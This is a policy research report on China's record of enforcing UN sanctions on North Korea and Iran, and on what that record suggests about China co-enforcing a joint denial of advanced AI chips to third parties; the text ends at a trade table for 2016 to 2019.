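# China's enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran as evidence for joint denial of AI chips

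## What UN sanctions require of China, and what joint chip denial would add

Since 2006 the UN Security Council has ordered all member states to withhold weapons, sensitive technology and much ordinary trade from North Korea, in order to slow its nuclear and missile programme. Between 2006 and 2010 it imposed narrower measures on Iran for the same purpose. China is a permanent member of the Council and voted for all of these resolutions up to 2017. It is also by far North Korea's largest trading partner and a major buyer of Iranian oil, so the effect of the sanctions depends heavily on how Chinese customs officers, banks and ministries apply them. Western governments accuse China of applying them loosely. China says it meets its obligations, and it now says that no UN sanctions on Iran remain in force.

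Several AI policy proposals would have the United States and China each keep advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, from agreed third parties. Under this arrangement, which this report calls joint denial, each country would police its own firms and rely on its rival to do the same. China has almost no history of restricting chips this way, so this report examines its nearly twenty years of history with UN sanctions on goods such as oil, coal and missile parts.

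### How a resolution reaches a Chinese firm

Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, member states agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, concludes that the Council must use its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter to set up a sanctions regime. The Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39) and may then order measures short of force, up to a complete break in economic relations (Article 41). The term "UN sanctions" refers to measures ordered under these powers, which bind China and every other member state.

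A decision of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China, like the other four, could even veto a resolution that penalised it for weak enforcement, because Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in certain votes on peaceful settlement, not in Chapter VII votes.

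The veto can also keep a measure in force. The North Korea sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But the mandate of the Panel of Experts, the UN investigators who reported on violations, had to be renewed every year. The panel ended on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal, though the bans themselves did not change. Eleven countries then set up a substitute outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026).

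Committees made up of all fifteen Security Council members oversee the sanctions day to day. The 1718 Committee, named after the first North Korea sanctions resolution, adds people and companies to the sanctions list, rules on exemptions and asks governments about alleged violations. According to the UN Security Council, it decides by consensus, so any member, permanent or not, can block a listing. The 1737 Committee had the same role for Iran.

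The UN Security Council and its committees have no customs officers. The Council's resolutions require states to prevent forbidden trade through their territory, by their nationals, or on ships and aircraft under their flag. A trading company in Dandong, on the North Korean border, is subject to Chinese law and inspection. If Chinese inspectors do nothing, no UN body can fine the company or search its warehouse.

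In *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime*, Niu (2024) traced how Beijing turns a resolution into domestic rules. The foreign ministry sends a circular with the text to all ministries and provincial governments, usually within two working days of the vote. The commerce ministry and the customs administration then publish the trade bans, typically within days or weeks. Lists of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, take much longer and appeared two to eight months after the circular. For example, the Council adopted resolution 2371 on 5 August 2017, and China published the matching list on 5 February 2018. Niu attributes the delay to the need for several agencies to decide together which items to name. AI chips are dual-use goods, so the process for dual-use goods is probably the better guide to how Beijing would handle them, although Niu does not discuss chips.

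States also have discretion over what the rules cover. Beyond its fixed lists, the Council requires each state to block any item that the state itself "determines" could contribute to North Korea's weapons programmes. Two governments can apply this catch-all clause in good faith and disagree about whether to block the same machine tool.

Governments are supposed to report on how they implement the sanctions, but many do not. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counted 110 national reports on resolution 2270 of March 2016 and only 60 on resolution 2397 of December 2017, from the UN's 193 members. Niu found that China files its reports on time, but such reports describe the rules a government has issued and contain little information about what crosses the border.

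### The resolutions on North Korea and Iran

The UN sanctions regime on North Korea consists of ten Security Council resolutions. The Council passed the first one five days after the country's first nuclear test, according to the *2018 Defense White Paper* from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense. The table lists the main measures each resolution added. The date of the last one comes from Uppsala University's *North Korea*.

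| Resolution | Adopted | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 | 14 October 2006 | Embargo on major arms and on goods for nuclear, missile and other weapons programmes; asset freezes; travel bans; the 1718 Committee |
| 1874 | 12 June 2009 | Wider arms embargo; limits on loans, grants and ship refuelling; the Panel of Experts |
| 2087 | 22 January 2013 | More names on the sanctions list |
| 2094 | 7 March 2013 | Ban on financial services and bulk cash that could help the weapons programmes |
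| 2270 | 2 March 2016 | Embargo on all arms; binding catch-all for dual-use goods; cargo inspections; first limits on coal and iron exports; aviation fuel |
| 2321 | 30 November 2016 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports; suspension of most scientific cooperation |
| 2356 | 2 June 2017 | More names on the sanctions list |
| 2371 | 5 August 2017 | Full ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no new joint ventures; limit on workers abroad |
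| 2375 | 11 September 2017 | Textile exports; closure of existing joint ventures; no new work permits; first cap on refined petroleum |
| 2397 | 22 December 2017 | Refined petroleum capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude oil at 4 million; ban on machinery, vehicles and metals; workers abroad to go home within 24 months |

Until 2016, the resolutions dealt mostly with weapons, sensitive technology and money. Less than two years later, they covered most of what North Korea sells and much of what it buys. This was a large change for China, because stopping coal means ending regular trade by mines and steelmakers across a land border, whereas stopping missile parts takes licensing officials and good intelligence. Chip denial would be more like the early entries in the table than the late ones, since it would involve few shipments of high-value items and officials would constantly have to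 judge who the real buyer is.

The Iran sanctions followed a different course, which Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) sets out:

- 2006 to 2010: the Council imposes sanctions, beginning with resolution 1737 of 23 December 2006.
- 2015: resolution 2231 suspends them in support of the JCPOA, the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, China and the United States among them.
- September 2025: France, Germany and the United Kingdom declare them restored through "snapback", a procedure in resolution 2231 that needs no new vote in favour; China and Russia reject the move.

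### UN sanctions and national ones

Much of what newspapers call Chinese sanctions-busting concerns unilateral sanctions, which one state or bloc imposes under its own law without a Security Council decision. Some of these, called secondary sanctions, penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned target.

A distributor in Southeast Asia would break US law if it sold restricted AI chips without an American licence to the local branch of a company headquartered in Beijing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that guidance the US Commerce Department issued in May 2026 kept a worldwide licence requirement for covered chips where the firms involved have their headquarters in China or certain other countries. The sale would not breach any Security Council resolution, because none restricts chip sales to China. If the buyer were North Korean, the sale would breach both US law and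 resolution 2397, whose machinery ban applies to customs categories that include computers and chips.

China treats only the Security Council's sanctions as legitimate. Niu notes that Beijing has consistently opposed the "wanton use" of unilateral sanctions, including those on North Korea and Iran, and found no public record of China ever imposing formal unilateral sanctions on North Korea. A fair test of China's reliability is therefore whether it enforces the Council's decisions, not whether it follows American rules it never accepted.

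The Security Council could adopt joint chip denial, which would make it a UN sanction like the others. A bilateral deal would bind China only because China had signed it, and would commit Beijing to withholding technology from third countries without a UN mandate.

### What the proposals for chip denial ask

Developers use AI chips in clusters, and a leading model takes thousands. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip in recent years, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The supply is unusually narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts state-of-the-art AI chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips and notes that many steps in making them each depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

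China is not on that list of countries, but it matters to any denial scheme for other reasons. Chinese firms, led by Huawei, make their own AI chips, though these are weaker so far. China also holds a large stock of foreign chips that someone could resell. It is the main target of current American controls, and joint denial would require it to help enforce a shared policy by policing its own firms and territory.

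*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for joint denial. It proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", defined as terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, inspectors would check that chips stay at their declared locations, and the chips' firmware could report their location or shut them down.

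The paper gives few specifics about what China should do. It suggests that if the United States starts to handle chips like fissile material, "it may likewise encourage China to do the same". It proposes urging Beijing to safeguard its own chips, on the grounds that no state gains when such capabilities reach unknown hands. The precedents it cites are Cold War cooperation on nuclear, biological and chemical arms, and the American programme that helped to secure Soviet weapons material after 1991. The section on chips contains no treaty text, no list of pariah states and no provision for the case where China agrees but enforces badly. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. The section therefore treats China both as a destination to block and as a future guard, without explaining how China would move from the first role to the second.

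Two proposals from later in 2025 give more detail on how joint denial could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an agreement whose members share a list of countries under export control, so that a sale would in effect need a licence from an international authority. It adds that the agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into the chips, which could prove to outsiders that their owner was respecting agreed limits. It applies this idea to buyers outside the agreement and to risky actors inside member states.

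*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to supply large quantities of top chips to any state that had not met international safeguards. The plan can work without Chinese enforcement because the five supplier countries are all American allies or partners. China might regain access to the chips by accepting verification. The case for involving China as an enforcer therefore gets stronger as its own chips improve and its stock of imported chips grows.

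*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the only paper that sets out in full what joint chip denial would require. Its draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development. No party could sell or transfer AI chips unless a joint technical body had authorised and tracked the sale. Transfers between members would normally be allowed, and export controls would mainly target states outside the agreement. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The treaty goes far beyond denying chips to third parties, because the United States and China would also accept limits on themselves. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist.

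Chinese views in 2026 suggest room for a narrower agreement. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection from a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, Chan suggested shared safety guidelines, exchange of information on dangerous users and a crisis hotline. In a reply, Zheng Lefeng supported restricting non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and "enabling inputs", which could include chips. Zheng also warned against "comprehensive technology denial regimes", and Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, wanted cooperation to build capacity in poorer countries, "not technological exclusion". Neither Zheng nor Qi endorsed withholding chips from a state.

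The US and China agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. Some American analysts would keep joint chip denial out of these talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises limiting them to shared technical risks and excluding export controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) instead proposes preparatory steps: tracking AI hardware, keeping its supply chain concentrated, and having the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are.

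### Four duties of a co-enforcer

Joint denial would require four things of both China and the United States. This list is an inference from comparing these proposals with the UN system, and none of the proposals sets it out this way.

Joint chip denial would require China and the United States to agree on targets. In the UN system, the Security Council names the country and a committee names the companies. Washington and Beijing would need their own list, or a rule for making one. Terrorist groups look like the easiest targets to agree on, given what Zheng writes. UN measures already forbid selling the chips to North Korea, so an agreement would mainly add attention and policing. Iran is harder because the two governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on it are in force.

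China would then have to write rules that a customs officer or a licensing clerk can use. American controls define restricted chips by performance thresholds, and a Chinese rule with a higher threshold would redirect buyers to Chinese sellers. China has the legal tools, since its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, provides for licences and for checks on end users and end uses. The thresholds would need regular revision as chips improve, so a delay of two to eight months for each new list would matter more with chips than with lathes.

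Policing firms is the largest task. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American controls assume an ability to check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred users from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities. China would face the same gaps, and it would have to monitor brokers and data-centre operators as well as chipmakers. The task may also be growing, because since January 2026 the United States has considered exports of H200-class and weaker chips to eligible Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming refusal. Beijing would have to prevent the re-export of any chips that arrive lawfully.

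Finally, China would have to accept monitoring by others. Scher and colleagues would require a register of chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before any planned transfer. They would also allow challenge inspections, in which one party asks to see a site it suspects. Their draft would allow American and Chinese intelligence services to verify compliance independently, so neither government would have to rely entirely on what a joint body agreed to report.

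## Four views of Beijing as a partner in enforcement

Banned goods have reached North Korea through China for years. Foreign officials and scholars disagree about why, and the reason matters more for a chip agreement than the quantity of goods. If Beijing lets the goods through on purpose, it would probably treat a chip agreement the same way. If it enforces sanctions when it feels threatened or when lax enforcement harms its interests, negotiators could try to build those conditions into an agreement. Chinese officials reject the accusation and put much of the blame for the deadlock over North Korea on American policy. Chips may also differ so much from coal and oil that the sanctions record is a poor guide to how China would enforce a chip agreement.

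### Unreliable by choice

The American commentator Gordon Chang takes the harshest view of Beijing. Chang (2025), in *China's Violation of Sanctions Vis-à-Vis North Korea*, argues that Xi Jinping has built a near-total surveillance state in which the Communist Party demands absolute obedience from officials, banks and companies. Such a government, he writes, "must know what is happening at its most sensitive borders". In his view, if it knows about a banned shipment and could stop it but doesn't, it has approved the shipment. He allows that the leaders may prefer not to know, but counts that as approval too.

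One motive, according to Chang, is that China's leaders want the Kim family to stay in power and regard the Korean peninsula as part of their sphere of influence. Chang adds that at a time of intense rivalry with Washington, Xi sees no reason "to help any American project", least of all against a neighbour that causes the United States so much trouble.

Alex Wong, then the US State Department's deputy special representative for North Korea, made a narrower accusation in 2020. Wong told a conference that China "has the resources" to enforce the sanctions in its own coastal waters but "chooses not to", according to the South China Morning Post's *US accuses China of violating North Korea sanctions, undermining denuclearisation efforts*. Wong added that Beijing was reviving trade with North Korea to secure its own reach into the country's economy. This accusation is easier to defend than Chang's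 because it requires only that a major naval power can police ships near its own coast, not that Beijing can see everything.

Bruce Klingner, a Korea specialist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reached a similar judgement from the pattern of enforcement over time. In *Chinese Foot-dragging on North Korea Thwarts U.S. Security Interests*, Klingner (2016) found that China tightened controls after North Korean tests and relaxed them within months. After the nuclear test of October 2006, for example, the customs office in the border city of Dandong closed for 40 days, yet trade over the following months was 21% higher than a year earlier. He concluded that occasional enforcement does "not equate to a change in Chinese policy".

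Cases of real enforcement are a problem for Chang's argument. Chang concedes that in 2024 customs officers at some crossings were strict enough to make traders remove zippers and mattress springs from their goods. Trade then moved to crossings with lax inspection, which Chang takes as proof that Beijing wanted the border to leak. But if lax inspection counts as evidence of what the leadership wants and strict inspection does not, hardly anything at the border could count against the theory.

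The historian Adam Cathcart writes in *Debating "lips and teeth"* that outsiders too often treat China as "a unitary actor" on North Korea, and that sanctions depend on the "participation - or passivity" of many Chinese groups. A provincial customs office in a town that depends on cross-border trade has different incentives from a state bank with business in New York. If Cathcart is right, some of the leakage comes from weak control or local interests, and a determined central government could reduce it.

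Chang, Wong and Klingner do not discuss AI chips in these works, but their reasoning suggests that Beijing would sign an agreement, publish rules and enforce them against buyers it distrusts, such as terrorist groups, while overlooking sales to governments it wants to keep close. It also suggests that penalties on individual firms would achieve little, because the trade would move to other firms. Chang says this happened in 2017, when Washington acted against the small Bank of Dandong and the North Korean business moved to China's four largest banks.

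Chang argues that China will evade sanctions "until it suffers real costs", and proposes sanctioning all Chinese banks and companies as if they were one organisation. A penalty that large would probably end any chip agreement it was meant to protect. Chang also assumes that Beijing responds to penalties, a position closer to that of those who see China as a conditional partner than the rest of the argument suggests.

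### A conditional partner

No author sets out this view in full, but several scholars each explain one condition under which China, or any state in its position, would help keep a technology from others.

China moved from criticising the global nonproliferation system in the early 1980s to supporting it with some reservations, according to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a book of the same name by Evan Medeiros, an American scholar of Chinese foreign policy. Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a significant part in this change by helping China recognise the dangers of proliferation and then alter its behaviour. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Gill and Medeiros report that from 1992 China signed three major arms control treaties it had attacked for years and began to build export controls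 based on law.

A simpler explanation is that China's interests changed. By the time it joined the effort against proliferation, it had a secure nuclear arsenal and did not want its neighbours to acquire one. North Korean weapons could push Japan to build its own. Self-interest would also explain why China was slower to restrain its missile exports, which threatened it less. If persuasion worked, Washington should start talking to Beijing about chips early and expect results over many years. If interests decided the matter, the timing for joint denial of chips looks poor, because China helped to deny others the bomb after it had its own, and its AI chips are still weaker than American ones. Beijing could see joint denial as a way to freeze the market while it is behind.

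Chinese enforcement may also depend on outside pressure. In early 2016 Chinese banks and traders cut back their North Korean business, but Klingner could not tell whether Beijing had ordered this or the firms feared a new American law that authorised secondary sanctions. The difference matters for chips because firms that fear losing access to the American market may comply even when their own government is half-hearted about enforcement. In *Getting China to Enforce Sanctions on North Korea*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jun (2013) judged that Beijing's incentives to enforce had grown but that the traditional obstacles remained. They expected "more lukewarm" enforcement than the press did.

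#### When partners want different things

In *Hard Target* (2016), the political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland explain why a state can undermine sanctions without opposing their purpose. The United States mainly wanted to put pressure on North Korea, while China, Russia and at times South Korea wanted to draw it into trade and talks. North Korea then did more of its business with whoever set the fewest conditions. As stricter countries cut their trade, China's share grew, and the outcome came to depend on the most lenient partner, which Haggard and Noland call a "weakest link" problem.

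In *A Roundtable Review of Hard Target* (Hastings, Gray and Rinna, 2018), Gray notes that South Korea, an American ally, also undercut Washington's strategy at times. Rinna gives the example of Russia, which obeyed a ban but weakened it by reading the term "luxury goods" narrowly, so its firms could continue trade that other countries considered forbidden. A Chinese ministry could likewise read the definition of a restricted AI chip narrowly.

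Haggard and Noland's work adds a warning about agreements between governments with different strategies. They do not claim that China enforces sanctions whenever it feels threatened. Washington and Beijing might both fear an Iranian AI programme with military uses, for example, and still disagree about whether isolation or trade would restrain it. Citing earlier work by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, they also suggest that improvised coalitions may find enforcement harder than lasting institutions do. A bilateral chip deal would begin as an improvised coalition.

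#### Who breaks sanctions, and for what

Bryan Early, another political scientist, studied 96 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002 to find out which countries undermine them. *Busted Sanctions* distinguishes two motives. Most "sanctions busters" want profit. Sanctions create shortages and remove competitors, so companies in well-placed countries step in and their governments protect the business. A smaller group gives the target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Early expects such aid only from a government that has a strong political motive, money to spare and no profitable way to help through trade.

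Early finds that close military allies of the United States are more likely than other countries to become commercial sanctions busters. They have large, open economies, and the alliance gives them political cover. The United Arab Emirates' trade on Iran's behalf sped up after it became a formal American ally in 1994. Early places China with the Soviet Union and Venezuela among the countries that bust sanctions for political reasons, but notes that China helped Cuba with both aid and trade after the Cold War.

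In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early estimated that support from a single commercial sanctions buster makes American sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year. Washington has sometimes persuaded or forced sanctions busters to stop, including the European Union and, in part, the Emirates over Iran, but Early describes this as difficult and costly.

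These numbers do not apply directly to chips. Early studied American sanctions, not UN ones, and counted them as successful when they achieved their political goals. Chip denial aims only to keep the target from assembling a large cluster. A country that smuggles in a few hundred chips has broken the ban but still cannot train a leading model that needs thousands. Early's account of motives applies better. It suggests that chips would leak through whichever trading hub offers the best profit, which could be a friend of Washington as easily as a friend of Beijing.

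#### Why rivals sometimes cooperate

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) ask why two rivals would restrict other countries together. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, they built a game-theoretic model, which works out each side's best choice given what the others will do, and tested it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that most countries gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily because they preferred this to a world full of nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the few that still wanted the bomb, which in their account was feasible only because there were so few.

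The superpowers had learned that nuclear weapons made allies harder to manage. France had become a difficult partner within NATO, and China had quarrelled with Moscow. According to *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a collection of reviews, collusion let the two superpowers share the burden of enforcement and kept each from exploiting the other's restraint. One of the reviewers, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, doubts that troublesome allies were the main cause of this collusion. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to the danger both sides faced once each could destroy the other. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points out that Coe and Vaynman leave open whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

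AI chips fit only part of this theory. The need to prevent exploitation clearly applies, because if American firms refused a customer and Huawei did not, China would gain the sale and the influence that comes with it. Both governments therefore have reason to want an agreement and to cheat on it. The small number of holdouts is harder to reproduce because almost every government wants AI chips for ordinary business, so joint denial would need a short list of targets. Beijing has also not yet had a troublesome ally use advanced AI to defy it, and it may not worry about this until it happens.

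Relations between the great powers have also worsened since Coe and Vaynman wrote. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that superpower cooperation used to support the nonproliferation system and that growing rivalry is now eroding it.

Together, these works suggest that China would enforce a chip ban unevenly but in a predictable pattern. Enforcement would probably be strongest against groups that could attack China itself, and after an incident that frightens Beijing. It would probably be weakest where Chinese firms have the most to gain, and fade when attention moves elsewhere. An agreement could counter this with regular checks and penalties that rise with the number of missing chips.

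### Beijing's account

Chinese officials say that China complies with UN sanctions. In May 2023 Yoon Suk-yeol, then president of South Korea, complained that China was not enforcing them on North Korea "at all". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that China was "faithfully fulfilling its due international obligations", according to Korea Pro's *Beijing responds to Yoon's criticism over North Korea sanctions enforcement*. Mao compared the critics' approach to climbing a tree to catch fish, a Chinese idiom for a method that cannot work.

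China's main argument is about what sanctions are for. Geng Shuang, China's deputy representative at the UN, told the Security Council in May 2025 that sanctions are "a means, not an end" and should serve a political solution. The resolutions on North Korea also contain passages on dialogue and on limiting humanitarian harm, and Geng said that no country may enforce the resolutions "selectively", as Asia Business Daily's *China* reported. China is usually the country accused of selective enforcement, but in Geng's account Washington is selective because it insists on the trade bans and neglects the talks.

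Geng is right that the resolutions call for a peaceful settlement. But the trade bans are binding, and they require states to stop coal and missile parts whether or not negotiations progress. The argument about purpose is stronger as a criticism of American strategy than as a defence of weak enforcement. China's argument about humanitarian harm has some outside support. Gray suggests that trade with China may have improved the lives of ordinary North Koreans, and that this should count if sanctions are unlikely to end the nuclear programme.

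China also objects to unilateral sanctions for commercial reasons. Klingner quotes a 2016 foreign ministry statement that such measures must not harm China's "reasonable interests". Beijing can therefore enforce a UN ban on a company while protesting an American penalty on the same company without seeing a contradiction.

All of this reflects distrust of Washington. Geng said that the United States should show goodwill first, and accused it of using the Korean issue to strengthen its military alliances. Beijing can also point out that the United States broke its commitments under the JCPOA by leaving in 2018, after negotiating the deal and voting for the resolution that endorsed it. Some American scholarship supports part of the complaint. In a review of *Hard Target*, Hastings notes that the United States in particular had trouble making credible offers to North Korea and sustaining them.

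Haggard and Noland show why demands that the other side go first are hard to settle. A side that is rewarded before it complies has little reason to comply, while a side that must comply first has to trust a promise. In 2001, President George W. Bush decided that North Korea had to change its behaviour before receiving concessions, and Geng makes the same demand in reverse. A chip agreement would run into this problem at once, since the first country to restrict its exporters would lose sales and have to hope that its rival followed.

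If Chinese officials mean what they say, Beijing would take a chip ban most seriously if the Security Council adopted it. It could also accept a bilateral agreement that it had helped to write, but it would reject one that amounted to enforcing an American list. It would want the agreement to specify how a country could get off the list, and it would probably relax enforcement once talks with that country began. It might also ask why it should help Washington deny chips to other countries while Washington withholds them from China.

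### A poor guide to chips

The argument that the sanctions record matters little for AI is an inference from several writings, none of which makes it directly. The reasoning is that both the goods and the motive are different.

Coal and oil are bulky and cheap, and many companies can supply them, whereas advanced AI chips come from a handful of companies. Whole towns on the Chinese side of the border depend on trade with North Korea, but few Chinese livelihoods depend on selling chips to a pariah state. Cutting off the North Korean trade could also destabilise a regime that Beijing wants to survive. A government that tolerates coal smuggling to prevent a collapse in North Korea would have no such reason to tolerate chip sales to a terrorist group.

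The argument from motive is that China may have its own reasons to fear the misuse of AI. MacCarthy and Schonander report that after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. The company gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their systems, but no Chinese institution was among them. China therefore has reason to worry about attackers with such tools, and it has fewer means than its rivals to prepare for them.

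If both governments fear the same thing, they may need to trust each other less. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, a term they take from the China analyst Matt Sheehan, in which each country does what it considers wise without making its actions conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce this, but each already had its own reasons to follow the policy. If China restricted chips for its own reasons too, its record of enforcing rules it accepted reluctantly would matter less.

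But MacCarthy and Schonander write about the risks of AI models, not hardware. They leave export controls out of the talks and reject trades such as better chips for China in return for Chinese limits on open-source models. A shared fear of misuse may therefore lead to an exchange of testing methods but not to talks about who may buy hardware.

China's open-source AI models are another reason for caution. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's AI models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them, and that Beijing uses this to spread its technology at home and abroad. A government deeply worried about dangerous users would probably hesitate to do so. Open models also change the task of chip denial, because a group that can download a capable model doesn't need to train one, and may need far fewer chips to run it than to train one.

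The differences between coal and chips can also make the sanctions record look too favourable. China has long-standing reasons to dislike a nuclear North Korea on its border, which may have made it enforce sanctions more strictly than it would enforce limits on AI chips in a distant country. It also wants its own chipmakers to grow, and foreign customers would help them. Anyone who dismisses the sanctions record therefore loses evidence for both pessimism and hope, and has to rely on what China has said about AI and its short history of controlling exports of its own technology.

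### What divides the four views

Six questions separate these positions, and evidence can at least partly answer each of them.

- Did Chinese enforcement ever bite? Those who see China as a conditional partner need at least one period in which it cut trade hard and kept the pressure on for longer than a diplomatic gesture requires. Klingner's account leads one to expect a few strict months followed by business as usual.
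- Are the violations chosen? If Chang is right, they should continue in places that Beijing controls well, such as large ports and state banks, even after other governments supply names and dates. If Cathcart is right, they should cluster where central control is weak or local officials profit.
- Will China accept monitors? Chang believes that Beijing opposes outside monitoring in order to hide its own violations. Its stated principles suggest that it would accept inspectors who answer to a body in which it has a vote, and reject those who answer to Washington and its allies.
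- Does China treat weapons goods more strictly than ordinary trade? Medeiros's history implies that it should, because it came to see proliferation as a danger. Equal laxity over coal and missile parts would favour Chang, and would be a bad sign for chips.
- Can the two governments agree on targets? Haggard and Noland's work suggests that a shared fear is not enough if they disagree about whether to isolate a country or trade with it.
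- Do chips differ enough to change the answers? This depends on how few companies can supply them, how easily inspectors can trace them after sale, and whether Chinese firms stand to earn more from selling them than Beijing fears from their misuse.

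## North Korea, 2016 to 2018: when China tightened enforcement

China has enforced the UN sanctions on North Korea in earnest at least once. In February 2017 it stopped buying North Korean coal, and over the following year it cut fuel sales and closed its customs posts to most North Korean exports. This strict enforcement lasted about sixteen months, much longer than the periods Klingner had found after earlier nuclear tests. It began to ease around mid-2018, although the UN bans had not changed.

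### Coal before and after February 2017

China bought more North Korean coal in 2016 than in 2015, even though UN Resolution 2270 banned imports of it in March 2016. China had won an exception for sales "exclusively for livelihood purposes" that did not fund the weapons programmes. It began applying the ban on 5 April, and imports fell sharply that month (NK News, *Resurgent imports of North Korean coal point to China's diminishing appetite*). But by August they had reached a record high (Katzeff Silberstein, 2019, *China's Sanctions Enforcement and Fuel Prices in North Korea*). From April to December, China imported 17 million tonnes, 7% more than in the same months of 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *China's February 2017 Suspension of North Korean Coal Imports*).

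In November 2016 the Security Council capped coal sales under the exception. It allowed one million tonnes for December, and China bought twice that. On 18 February 2017, China's commerce ministry and customs administration suspended all coal imports from North Korea for the rest of the year. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order also covered shipments whose import applications customs had not yet processed.

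Chinese officials said they had suspended coal imports because they were close to the annual UN limit. 38 North's *The Myth of China's Coal Imports from North Korea* (2017) put January and February imports at 2.67 million tonnes, which was 36% of the volume and 55% of the value allowed for the year. On these figures, China was not close to the 2017 limit and went well beyond its UN duty by suspending imports. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, if the excess imports from December 2016 also count, China had bought 91% of the value allowed for December and 2017 combined. On that basis, the suspension cost North Korea perhaps $30 million. But the Chinese commerce minister had referred only to 2017, and China was giving up coal that cost about $80 a tonne when similar coal sold in China for about $130.

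### How the orders went out

China issued instructions on UN sanctions as promptly in 2016, when enforcement was lax, as in 2017, when it was strict. Niu lists foreign ministry circulars on 4 March and 1 December 2016 and on 6 June, 8 August and 12 September 2017, each issued one to four days after the Security Council's vote. The State Council, China's cabinet, authorises the circulars, and copies go to key departments of the Communist Party, the armed forces and the legislature. The commerce ministry and customs then issue trade notices, which are administrative documents and can be drafted faster than formal regulations. Coal imports from North Korea rose after the March 2016 circular, so prompt instructions are poor evidence that enforcement will follow.

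In 2017 China also published notices that barred new joint ventures with North Korea and ordered existing North Korean businesses in China to close. The notices probably had little effect on new investment. *China-DPRK Trade* (Haggard and Zhang, 2024) found that Chinese direct investment in North Korea had fallen to a very low level after 2013 and was close to zero by 2017.

China's enforcement of financial sanctions is much harder to track. Niu found no public document showing how China carries them out. China's reports to the 1718 Committee attribute enforcement only to "the competent Chinese authorities", probably the banking regulator. Outsiders rely on press reports. CCAS's *CHINA-NORTH KOREA* summarises a Reuters report that the central bank told Chinese banks on 18 September 2017 to refuse new North Korean customers and wind down existing loans. Staff at the four largest state banks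 had described a similar halt a week earlier, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *China closes more RMB bank accounts linked to North Korea*. Donald Trump then announced that China had told its banks to stop all business with North Korea, but the Chinese foreign ministry denied that China had gone that far.

None of these sources discusses chips, but if Beijing enforced a chip agreement by giving Chinese chip sellers unpublished orders to refuse certain buyers, Washington would have to judge the orders by their results.

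### What Chinese customs recorded

The table combines figures from Chen, Qiu and Woo's *China's Imports from N.Korea Plummet in December*, the South China Morning Post, and 38 North's *China-North Korea Trade* (2020). The 2016 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Chen, Qiu and Woo reported for 2017. The last column adds an estimate for crude oil, which China leaves out of its statistics.

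| Year | Imports from North Korea | Exports to North Korea | Exports with estimated crude oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2.6 billion | about $3.1 billion | – |
| 2017 | $1.72 billion | $3.34 billion | about $3.6 billion |
| 2018 | $210 million | $2.18 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| 2019 | still marginal | – | about $2.9 billion |

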